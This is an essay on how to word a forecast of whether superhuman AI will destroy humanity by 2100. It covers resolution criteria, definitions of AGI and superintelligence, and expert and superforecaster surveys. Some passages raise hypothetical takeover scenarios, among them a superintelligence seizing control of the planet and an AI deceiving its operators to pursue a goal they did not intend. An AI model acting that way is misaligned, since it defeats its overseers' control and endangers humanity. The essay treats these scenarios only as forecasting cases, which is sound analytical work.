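# Forecasting whether superhuman AI will destroy humanity: defining the AI and attributing the catastrophe to it

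## What a forecast about superhuman AI and human destruction has to specify

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill most or all people, or take away humanity's control over its future, within a stated period. AI researchers give these estimates in surveys, practiced forecasters give them in organized tournaments, and anyone with an account can post them on public forecasting websites. The estimates differ enormously, partly because people expect different things of AI and partly because they interpret the question differently.

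The draft question "Will superhuman AI destroy humanity by 2100?" is ambiguous in four ways. "Superhuman AI" could mean a program that beats the typical office worker at most office jobs, or one that beats every expert at everything. "Destroy humanity" could mean that nobody survives, that a tenth of the population dies, or that people live on with no say in what happens to them. "Destroy" also implies that AI causes the catastrophe, but it doesn't specify how large AI's part must be, such as whether it counts if AI only helped design the weapon. Finally, "by 2100" doesn't specify which event must happen by then. For example, an AI system might seize power in 2095 and the last people might die in 2110.

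The closest question to this one that researchers have put to forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. AI counts as a proximate cause, roughly, if the deaths would not have happened without its recent and substantial involvement. This wording specifies the destruction and the date, and partly specifies the causal link, but it doesn't require the AI to be superhuman.

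A lot hangs on these choices, as two readings of the draft question show.

| Part of the question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task | Outperforms the typical worker at most paid work |
| The destruction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years |
| The causal link | The AI is a proximate cause of the deaths | The AI contributes substantially to the deaths |
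| The date | The population falls below 5,000 before January 1, 2100 | The deaths begin before January 1, 2100 |

The same person could consistently give 1 percent to the narrow reading and 20 percent to the broad one. Every future that satisfies the narrow reading also satisfies the broad one, so the broad one must be at least as probable, and it can be much more probable. For example, a plague that terrorists design with an AI's help and that kills a billion people would satisfy the broad reading but not the narrow one. Two people who give 1 percent and 20 percent may therefore expect the same future and only be using different readings.

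The draft question says "superhuman AI", but much of the debate uses two other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ over which humans set the level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. "Superhuman" is looser than either term because it can describe a program that surpasses humans only at chess.

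People who argue about AI risk often use "p(doom)" to mean someone's probability that AI ends in disaster. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the more specific claims the term can refer to: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives if it arrives, or the same for superintelligence (ASI). An estimate that assumes AGI arrives is a conditional probability, and it can be much higher than the probability of the same disaster without that assumption. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of ASI before 2100, and a 30 percent chance of extinction if ASI comes, puts the chance of extinction by that route at 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. Both 30 and 6 percent are honest answers to the draft question, because it doesn't specify whether to assume that superhuman AI arrives.

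*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) includes a tree of such conditions. It puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1, 5, 8 or 20 percent, depending on whether AI is strong at software engineering by 2030 and whether annual world economic growth exceeds 15 percent by 2045. The numbers are made up for the example, but a single forecaster could hold all four at once because each applies under different conditions.

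A forecaster's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. In their surveys, McCaslin and colleagues checked that nobody's overall probability of extinction was lower than their probability of a given warning sign multiplied by their probability of extinction given that sign. So a forecaster who puts extinction at 1 percent and the warning sign at 20 percent can put extinction at no more than 5 percent if the sign appears.

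### How a forecasting question works

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for the same list of questions, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Tetlock (2014) argued in *Forecasting tournaments* that losers come under pressure to rethink faster in a tournament, where everyone has to make transparent claims, than in ordinary debate, which offers plenty of rhetorical cover for failed forecasts. In such a debate, someone who predicts that superhuman AI will soon destroy humanity can say twenty years later that the AI built so far was not really superhuman.

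Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called the top 2 percent of its participants superforecasters. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, they scored 30 to 40 percent better than the project's forecasters as a whole. The word now means a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the tournament's questions had a horizon of less than a year, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. The draft question, by contrast, has a horizon of more than seventy years, and many answers to it are below 1 percent.

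A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true, before it can be scored. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of a commercial forecasting tool, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The question has no answer until somebody settles whether the robotaxi company expands when it issues a press release, obtains a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and those events can be months apart. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, one of the larger public forecasting sites, tell writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, work through edge cases in advance and say what happens if the source stops publishing. Dates also have to be explicit. The site's *Question Approval Checklist* advises against phrases like "in the next 100 years" because ten years later a reader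 may not be able to tell when the hundred years began.

Someone also has to decide how the forecast resolves. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do this, often relying on what an outside source has published, and the site rejects most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Establishing whether billions of people had died would take less time than that, but a commission of inquiry could need years to determine whether AI was responsible.

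The clairvoyant test, which Metaculus credits to Tetlock, is a quick way to check whether a question is worded precisely enough. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer yes or no without asking what the writer meant. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that fails, because it leaves unclear what a goal is and how to tell one kind of goal from another.

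The draft question fails too. Suppose the clairvoyant sees a 2099 in which 300 million people are alive, most of the others having died in a plague that a small group designed with the help of an AI system. The clairvoyant knows every death and every line of the system's code, and still has to ask whether the system was superhuman, whether 300 million survivors amount to destruction, and whether the culprit was the system or the group. To the question from *Conditional Trees* the answer is an immediate no. (Passing the test is only a minimum, though. A clairvoyant knows things that no committee could ever find out, such as what an AI system would have done if nobody had stopped it.)

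Criteria also help only if forecasters have them in mind. The model script McCaslin and colleagues published for their expert interviews advises the interviewer to have an exact definition of the outcome ready in case someone asks. Interviewees who don't ask may take the outcome "in a common sense way". That is reasonable in a conversation about warning signs, where the final number is secondary, but some interviewees may have had something other than 5,000 survivors in mind.

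Unlike a question about Waymo, a question about extinction leaves nobody to collect the winnings if the answer is yes. *Best practices for question writing* describes a forecaster who is asked whether the world will end in 2024 and enters 1 percent, or whatever minimum the site allows, regardless of what they believe. A higher number would score better only if the world ended, and the forecaster would then be dead. To get around this, Karger and colleagues proposed splitting highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer, so the results come in days instead of decades. The method rewards agreement, and they concede that teams may agree because they share a misconception. It also works only if both teams understand the question in the same way, so the wording matters more.

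### False positives and false negatives

A question can pass the clairvoyant test even if its criteria don't match the event people fear. The criteria might be met without the event happening (a false positive), or the event might happen without meeting the criteria (a false negative).

A forecasting question can resolve in a way that doesn't match the event people care about. The Good Judgment Project used a question about loss of life in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims. Anyone asking it wants to know about armed conflict, but *Best practices for question writing* points out that under one version of the wording, a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved it as yes. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes the opposite error in a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North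 Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it on national security grounds. The market resolved as no, which cost traders money.

McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers think of likely cases of both kinds before choosing a wording, but their questions show how hard it is to exclude them all. One warning sign, "administrative disempowerment", counts as present if by 2030 AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A faulty program that removed that many eligible voters from the electoral roll by mistake would meet this condition, even though it would hardly be the AI takeover the experts had in mind.

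The extinction question can be tested the same way. If a nuclear war started because a crude image classifier mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, and fewer than 5,000 people survived, the answer would be yes, because AI was a proximate cause, even though nothing superhuman was involved. If a superintelligent system took control of the planet and kept 10,000 people in a reserve, the answer would be no, although most people who worry about superhuman AI would say that their fear had come true. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts of existential risk are at least equally concerned about such outcomes, which would be similarly bad without involving extinction.

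Changing the threshold mostly replaces one error with the other. If destruction means that at least a tenth of humanity dies, the plague with 300 million survivors counts, but so might a conventional world war in which both sides happened to use AI for targeting. If it means that no more than 5,000 people survive, neither the war nor the plague counts.

When a question's wording doesn't match its intent, forecasters who predict according to the intent lose out if the question is settled by its wording, as Gil explains and as happened to the traders in the missile market. Forecasters who foresee the mismatch will predict according to the wording, and the person who asked will get an accurate answer to a question they weren't interested in. The second outcome is the one to worry about with extinction. A superforecaster's 0.5 percent for "fewer than 5,000 people" may be an excellent estimate,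 but a minister who reads it as the chance of an AI disaster will have badly misunderstood it.

One remedy is to leave room for judgment. Question writers can settle the details in advance, or they can state principles and a procedure for deciding the details later. *Systematizing epistemics* argues that this choice deserves more open discussion than it gets. A trusted arbiter could look at the 10,000 people in the reserve and rule that the catastrophe had occurred. But forecasters would then have to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the events, and for a question that runs to 2100, nobody knows who the arbiter will be or whether the institution that appoints one will still exist. Metaculus recommends breaking a vague question into several precise ones. That seems better here, even though, as Gil warns, each extra question leaves forecasters less attention for the others.

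### What is left when definitions agree

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AI. Much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive comes from people predicting different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because one is predicting when the first system will have a given ability and the other is predicting when it will affect the economy. In surveys, the dates experts give for AGI differ by decades depending on how it is defined.

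Forecasters who use the same definition still disagree substantially. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They trace the differences over timing to three questions of fact: whether today's methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data or the field needs new ideas, how fast such systems will change the economy once they exist, and how quickly AI will keep improving after it reaches human level, a process known as takeoff.

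Takeoff may matter most for the draft question, since someone who expects it to last weeks will see little chance of catching a mistake in time. But it too needs defining. According to the review, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI, and calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. An apparent disagreement about how fast takeoff will be can therefore be partly a disagreement about what "slow" means.

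The RAND finding is a judgment about a literature, and nobody has measured how much of the disagreement is about the meanings of words. Language models drafted most of the review, which RAND staff directed and checked, and it mainly covers when AGI will arrive rather than whether it will kill people. McCaslin and colleagues have more direct evidence on extinction. They asked eight superforecasters and eleven experts how likely it was that the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The superforecasters all answered below 1 percent, while the experts averaged 17 percent. The superforecasters had already taken part in a long joint project with people who were worried about AI, so they hadn't simply missed the experts' arguments. Because the researchers deliberately surveyed a skeptical group and a worried one, the size of the gap is weak evidence about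 experts or forecasters in general, but the two groups were disagreeing about the same event.

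## Which humans, which tasks and by how much: definitions of superhuman AI

Unlike the question from *Conditional Trees*, the draft question requires the AI to be superhuman, so its writer has to decide which humans the AI must outperform, at which tasks and by how much. The writer also has to decide how fast and how cheaply the AI must work, and what tools the humans may use. Definitions of "superhuman" often omit speed, cost and tools, although these can affect which AIs qualify as much as the other choices do.

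One of the earliest definitions comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had in mind a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition is stricter than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could set off the same process. (Good was hopeful about all this, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.)

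Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and most later writers start from this definition. Bostrom describes three forms it could take. It could think like a human but much faster, it could consist of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today, or it could think better than humans, as humans think better than other animals.

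Neither definition contains a number. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, ranks systems by percentile against adults who have the relevant skill. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms every human. A system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks counts as ASI. The Exceptional level was called Virtuoso until a 2025 revision, which changed little else in this ranking.

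*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team, later set a much higher standard by comparing the AI with a coordinated group of experts the size of a large corporation.

| Definition | Humans it must outperform | Tasks | Margin | Speed and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses them | Not specified |
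| Bostrom | Humans in general | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds them | Greater speed can be enough; tools not specified |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Speed not specified; tools left open |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably outperforms them | About ten times faster; humans have 2010 technology |

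### Which humans

Suppose 2 percent of adults can program. A system that is better than half of the programmers is better than 99 percent of adults, because it also beats everyone who can't program. Morris and colleagues would rate this system Competent at programming, but it would rate as Exceptional if they compared it with all adults instead of only programmers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the levels, proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This comparison suits faculties everybody uses, but it would overstate the AI's ability at skills that few people have.

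"Outperforms every human" can also mean two things. One is having a wider range of high-level ability than any person, which a system at the 99th percentile in every field would already have, since nobody is in the top 1 percent at everything. Morris and colleagues mean the harder standard of beating the best person at each task. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, on the website Keep the Future Human, describes a similar level, at or above the top experts in essentially everything. It points out that no human has this kind of intelligence, though a large collection of experts would have it between them. It calls this level "full" AGI and keeps "superintelligence" for something beyond it.

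Beating each expert separately is easier than beating them all together. The best engineer in the world can't build an airliner alone, and an AI slightly better than that engineer couldn't either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the largest possible group for comparison when they wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". A forecast about human destruction should compare the AI with some kind of group, because an AI that set out to destroy humanity would face governments, armies and companies.

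If a definition compares the AI with groups of humans, it should also allow the AI to work as a group. One copy of a program that exactly matches the best living virologist adds one colleague, but 100,000 copies would form a larger research group than any university could assemble. Genewein and colleagues note that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and they chose large groups of experts as the comparison partly to avoid having to define where an individual ends and a collective begins.

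### Which tasks

If outperforming humans at one task is enough to make an AI superhuman, chess programs have been superhuman for years. Morris and colleagues also count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. People who ask whether superhuman AI will destroy humanity don't mean programs like these, so the question has to require an AI that outperforms humans at a range of tasks.

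Morris and colleagues classify the breadth of an AI system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to this and proposed five levels of generality. A system at the fourth level can operate across most areas of human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that a system at the highest level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

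How dangerous a superhuman AI would be could depend on whether the definition requires it to outperform humans at most tasks or all of them. If the requirement were 90 percent of a list of 1,000 tasks, the 100 tasks a system fails might include making plans that last for months and noticing when someone is lying to it. A system that can do neither would have trouble overpowering anyone. If the requirement were 99.9 percent, a system that failed two trivial tasks would not count as superhuman but could still be extremely dangerous. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 percent, and they don't specify it. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required at every level.

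Someone also has to decide which tasks go on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, finds that Google DeepMind's framework has no set procedure for revising its levels or its choice of tests, and that these decisions remain tied to the company. Google DeepMind also builds the systems that would be tested, so a forecast that relied on its ruling would partly be a forecast of what the company will announce.

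Most definitions leave out physical work, which is sensible for this question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. OpenAI's charter instead refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An advantage of this definition is that wages can be measured, but some of the abilities that matter most in a catastrophe, such as hiding one's intentions from an auditor, have no obvious wage.

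### By how much, how fast and at what cost

No one can check whether an AI would "far surpass" or "greatly exceed" humans until the margin has a unit. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures the margin in standard errors. For each family of tasks, it subtracts the average score of a team of experts from the AI's average score, then divides the result by the standard error of that difference. The AI is superhuman at that family of tasks if the final number reaches a set level, for instance 2.

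The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the same AI can fail this test with few tasks and pass it with many. Suppose the AI averages 81 points and the experts 80, and the difference varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2, so the AI's margin is 0.5 standard errors and it fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, so the margin is 2 standard errors and it passes. The test measures how sure we can be that the AI is better, but an AI that is reliably better by only one point in eighty is no closer to destroying humanity than the experts are.

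Dividing the gap between an AI's score and the human average by the spread of human scores avoids this. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a mathematics contest on which people averaged 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so it was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the human average. More questions would make that figure more precise without pushing it upward. Morris and colleagues suggest capping such figures, for example at 3, so that extreme results don't outweigh the rest, but the cap gives a system slightly better than nearly everyone the same score as one that no human team could ever match.

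An AI can exceed humans in speed as well as in the quality of its work. Bostrom would count an AI with ordinary human judgment as superintelligent if it thought a thousand times faster than a human. An AI that needs fifty years to produce a better plan than any human team is superhuman in a sense that hardly matters. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking. They still want it measured everywhere, since a self-driving car, for example, must recognize a hazard in time to react.

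Cost matters because it determines how many people can run the system. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the definition of "superhuman" sets no price limit, a forecaster may have to count a system that one government can afford to run once. If the AI must be cheaper than the people it replaces, it would qualify some years later, but the delay would be shorter for an AI that replaces a large team. Ten thousand experts working for ten years at $200,000 a year each would cost $20 billion.

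I would leave price out of the draft question because a single expensive system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What tools the humans may use

Whether an AI is superhuman depends on which tools the humans are allowed to use. A pocket calculator outperforms any unaided person at long division but has no advantage over a person with another calculator. Similarly, a chess program outperforms an unaided grandmaster but has no advantage over one who can consult a chess program.

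Morris, Altman and colleagues compare AI models with unaided people, and call this a simplification. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same tools, because modern AI systems come with search engines and other programs built in, and separating them is becoming impractical. But if the AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the right comparison may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since the car would replace that driver.

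Over a forecast that runs to 2100, tools will change, and so will the human abilities that AI is compared with. People with better technology and education can do more, so AI has to improve to stay ahead of them. Genewein and colleagues describe an absurd extreme, in which humans may use any technology and can therefore match ASI at any task by first building ASI and then having it do the task. Under that definition, no AI could ever be superhuman.

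They solve this by holding the humans' technology fixed. Their ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. A group of that size is comparable to a whole specialized research field. The ASI must also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more, so it should take at most a year to do what takes the experts a decade. It must do this on virtually all tasks, which rules out systems like AlphaFold.

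The early date closes the loophole, because they judge that such a group could not build ASI first and then use it. That seems right, since the real AI field kept getting newer chips from 2010 to 2020 and still did not build ASI.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition has the advantage of needing no date, but they rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher standard, possibly much higher, because people may go on improving the results of AI systems that already outperform any group of unaided humans. It also encourages the mistaken idea that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking to what an ASI does, they would still have to direct it toward results that humans find worthwhile.

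Freezing the technology at a fixed date gives forecasters a stable threshold, but makes the threshold less useful for judging how dangerous an AI that crosses it would be. An AI that passes the test in 2060 will have beaten the experts of 2010, while anyone it threatens will have the tools of 2060, including other AI systems that may be nearly as good.

The comparison group is also hypothetical. In 2026 AI systems proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under an outside force. Mathematicians had not managed to prove this, but tens of thousands of them had never worked on the problem for ten years under one coordinated plan. Even though the result is beyond doubt, we can only guess whether the AI systems would have outperformed such a group.

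### A scale with no humans on it

Comparison with people could be dropped altogether if there were an absolute measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

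- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
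- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's rewards across every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only tallies which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

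Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. Every agent gets a single number, and the human level has no special significance on the scale. AGI and ASI are two regions with a wide gap between them, and AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is at the far end. They conclude that they don't need an exact threshold for either term. That is reasonable for a study of how AI might develop, but a forecast must resolve as yes or no, so it needs a threshold that the continuum doesn't provide.

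No one can calculate a real system's score exactly either, because K cannot be computed. Finding the shortest program that produces a given description would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the score is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and proposes an approximation. But every approximation has to measure program length in a particular programming language. If a change of language makes one environment's description 20 bits longer and leaves the others unchanged, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million.

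The score may also measure the wrong thing for forecasting human survival. Nearly all of the environments in E have nothing to do with Earth, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds is not what matters in this one. A forecaster wants to know how an AI would perform on Earth, a single, very complicated environment with eight billion people.

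### Whether a single line makes sense

AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Averaging the two scores puts it about half a standard deviation above humans, which misrepresents its ability in both areas. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes from this unevenness that there is no clear finish line for AGI, and recommends watching three dangerous abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research.

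Morris, Altman and colleagues reply that a system's general level can be defined as its floor, the standard it reaches even where it is weak, with peaks of ability rising above it. On this view a line does exist, and an AI crosses it when its worst important ability does. In their example the floor rose quickly. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both tests. (Two tests are only an illustration, and they expect unevenness to last.)

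A floor on abilities makes "superhuman AI" well defined, but it excludes the most worrying cases. Morris, Altman and colleagues themselves think that systems that are good enough at some tasks could transform society long before their weakest abilities reach the level of AGI. An AI that is superhuman at designing viruses but hopeless at running a business could help to kill billions of people without being generally superhuman. But an AI with large gaps in its abilities would probably need human help to carry out a long and varied plan, so it is less likely to take over by itself. *Superintelligence Strategy*, despite its doubts about AGI, reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. Uneven abilities would no longer matter at that level, because even the weakest would exceed ours.

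Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human performance is the wrong standard. They say humans seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and people call him good only because other people are worse. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would judge a system by how fast it learns a new task.

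Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that the brain is extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They may well be right about what AI researchers should aim for, though their own definition still uses "exceed humans" as its test. But that matters much less for a forecast of human destruction. Humans are the ones who would have to stop the AI, so we need to know how it compares with them, even if their abilities are mediocre compared with what is possible. The point about learning still applies. A system that knows no virology today but could surpass every virologist after a week of study should count as superhuman at virology, and a definition based only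 on what a system can do immediately would exclude it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger to people comes from power, the ability to change the world around you, rather than from intelligence itself. Even a stupid system could end civilization if it were in charge of nuclear missiles. More capability doesn't automatically bring more power, because people decide what an AI system is connected to and what it is allowed to do. A brilliant system on an isolated computer can do very little. Human abilities also aren't fixed by biology, since people have always used technology to extend them.

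Those who fear superintelligence reply that ability is a means of getting power. Morris and colleagues, for instance, mention an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a goal they didn't intend. How much power ability can bring is an open question. Genewein and colleagues stress that even an ASI would be bound by physics and incomplete information, and that it couldn't shorten experiments that can't be simulated. An ASI that needed to observe how a virus infects people, for example, would have to wait for the infections to happen. But Genewein and colleagues add that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible.

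Breaking the forecast into steps makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of ASI before 2100, a 10 percent chance that it then gains enough power to destroy humanity, and a 40 percent chance that it would use that power to do so. The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 percent. A reader persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the 50 percent and the 40 percent, lower the middle figure to 1 percent, and arrive at 0.2 percent. The two would still agree about how intelligent AI will become. Defining "superhuman" to include having power would combine the first two steps and hide where they differ. It is better to use the word only for ability, and to deal with power when specifying how the AI causes the deaths.

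### Rewriting "superhuman AI"

The definition by Genewein and colleagues is the best starting point for the draft question, because it settles more of the choices than the other definitions do and its human baseline is fixed. Two changes would improve it. Restricting it to cognitive tasks keeps an AI from failing because it can't do physical tasks such as folding laundry, and counting any time the AI spends learning a task toward its time limit settles how to treat systems that have to study first. "AI" here includes any number of copies working together, at any cost.

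The high bar for "superhuman" lowers the forecast. Morris and colleagues expect many of the concerns about existential risk to arise already at the Exceptional level, where a system matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults. If such a system destroyed humanity, the answer to the rewritten question would be no. The answer would also be no if a system superhuman only at virology did so. These cases are better covered by separate questions, because a lower bar would also admit many systems that nobody thinks of as superhuman.

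With that choice made, the draft question becomes:

"Will superhuman AI destroy humanity by 2100? Superhuman AI here means AI that can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, taking no more than a year when the experts have ten years and the technology of 2010."

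## Setting a threshold and checking whether an AI has crossed it

The draft question now defines superhuman AI, but two forecasters could still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. Someone has to decide how many tasks count as "virtually all", how often an AI must win to do so "reliably", and who judges the result. People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI have already had to make such choices, which greatly affect their answers. In one tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. But when the organizers asked them afterward about "AGI", they gave a median probability of 13 percent that it would arrive by 2070.

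### Ability, use and effects

Sarma and colleagues sort thresholds into three stages. At the capability stage, the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, people have built that ability into widely used products or into their daily work. At the social transformation stage, its effects begin to show in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

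The stages can be far apart in time. American factories had been adopting electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the whole sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that such delays will recur, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout.

A labor ministry can use the later stages as its threshold, but they don't suit the draft question because a catastrophe could happen before an AI reaches them. Suppose a company finishes a superhuman system in March, tells nobody, and loses control of it in June. If the threshold were a change in employment or economic growth, statisticians would not have recorded one in time, and the question would resolve as no even though superhuman AI had destroyed humanity.

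A threshold could also be set on what goes into a system, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Governments can check this more easily than ability. But the same amount of computing can produce systems of very different ability, and a developer can stay just below the threshold, so Sarma and colleagues recommend such thresholds only as a supplement.

### Every task or every job

Katja Grace and colleagues run large surveys that ask AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes an early round's definition, which requires machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a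 far lower standard, so the two surveys' dates for HLMI can't be compared directly.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median date respondents gave was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by treating full automation as a threshold of deployment, which machines cross only when the economy puts them to work. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and on that wording the gap makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Perhaps respondents pictured isolated problems when they read "task" and a working hospital when they read "occupation".

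People answer the same question differently when its wording changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the median forecast by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. For comparison, the median forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them.

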